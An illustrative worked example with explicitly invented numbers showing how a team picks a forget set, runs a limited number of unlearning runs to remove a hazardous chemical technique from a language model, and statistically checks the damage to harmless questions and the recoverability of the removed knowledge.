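The numbers in this example are invented. A team wants to remove a hazardous chemical technique from a model with eight billion parameters. It has 20 candidate forget sets of 500 passages each, and any of them would meet the request. The team can do only five full runs, far too few to train the kind of screening auditor that Su and colleagues propose. Before starting, it decides that the unlearned model may fail at most 5% of the harmless questions that the original model answers well. It also chooses a retain set, some medical texts to monitor, and 300 random harmless questions.

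The cheap checks come first.

| Check | Computation | Sets left | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text distance, and reading the closest passages | Minutes on a laptop | 20 → 17 | Drop three sets that nearly duplicate medical texts |
| The model's loss on the forget passages | One forward pass per passage | 17 → 13 | Drop four sets of facts the model mostly doesn't know |
| Overlap of hidden states with the medical texts | Forward passes on the medical texts | 13 → 8 | Drop the five sets with the most overlap |
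| A tiny step along each forget gradient | One gradient per set, then forward passes | 8, ranked | Run the first, the second and the fifth |

Text distance predicts the ranking of damage only weakly, so the team drops only the clearest cases at the first check. It runs the fifth-ranked set to test the ranking. If that set does much worse than the first two, the team can trust the ranking more. The team stops all runs at the same rise in forget loss.

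| Run | Forget set | Change | Rise in loss on medical texts | Harmless questions that now fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | – | 0.12 | 12 of 300 (4%) |
| 2 | Second | – | 0.31 | 33 of 300 (11%) |
| 3 | Fifth | – | 0.28 | 27 of 300 (9%) |
| 4 | First | New random seed | 0.19 | 18 of 300 (6%) |
| 5 | First | Nearest retain texts drawn more often | 0.10 | 9 of 300 (3%) |

After three runs, the first set is clearly ahead, but the fifth has done slightly better than the second, so the finer order means little. The team therefore uses its fourth run to repeat the best one. The repeat exceeds the 5% limit, which shows that the earlier result was partly luck. For the last run, the team keeps the same forget set but changes how it samples the retain set. This gives the best result so far, but the team can't attribute the improvement to the sampling, because two runs with identical settings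 had already differed by two points. If this run had also exceeded the limit, the team would have proposed an output filter to the requester.

The team now has a candidate model with a measured failure rate of 3%, but it shouldn't trust that figure yet. Nine failures out of 300 are compatible with a true rate of 1.6% to 5.6%, and choosing the best of five runs biases the estimate downward. The team writes 2,000 new harmless questions, has people check a sample of the written answers, and finds 76 failures. The new estimate is 3.8%, with a range of about 3.0% to 4.7%, which is within the limit.

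The team next tests the model with questions built from keywords in the forget set, searches for latent holes, and tries to recover the technique through rephrased prompts and a short round of fine-tuning on harmless text. The search finds 40 holes, mostly about cleaning products and gardening. The team lists them in the model's documentation but doesn't fix them, because fine-tuning on them could bring the technique back and the team has no runs left to start again.
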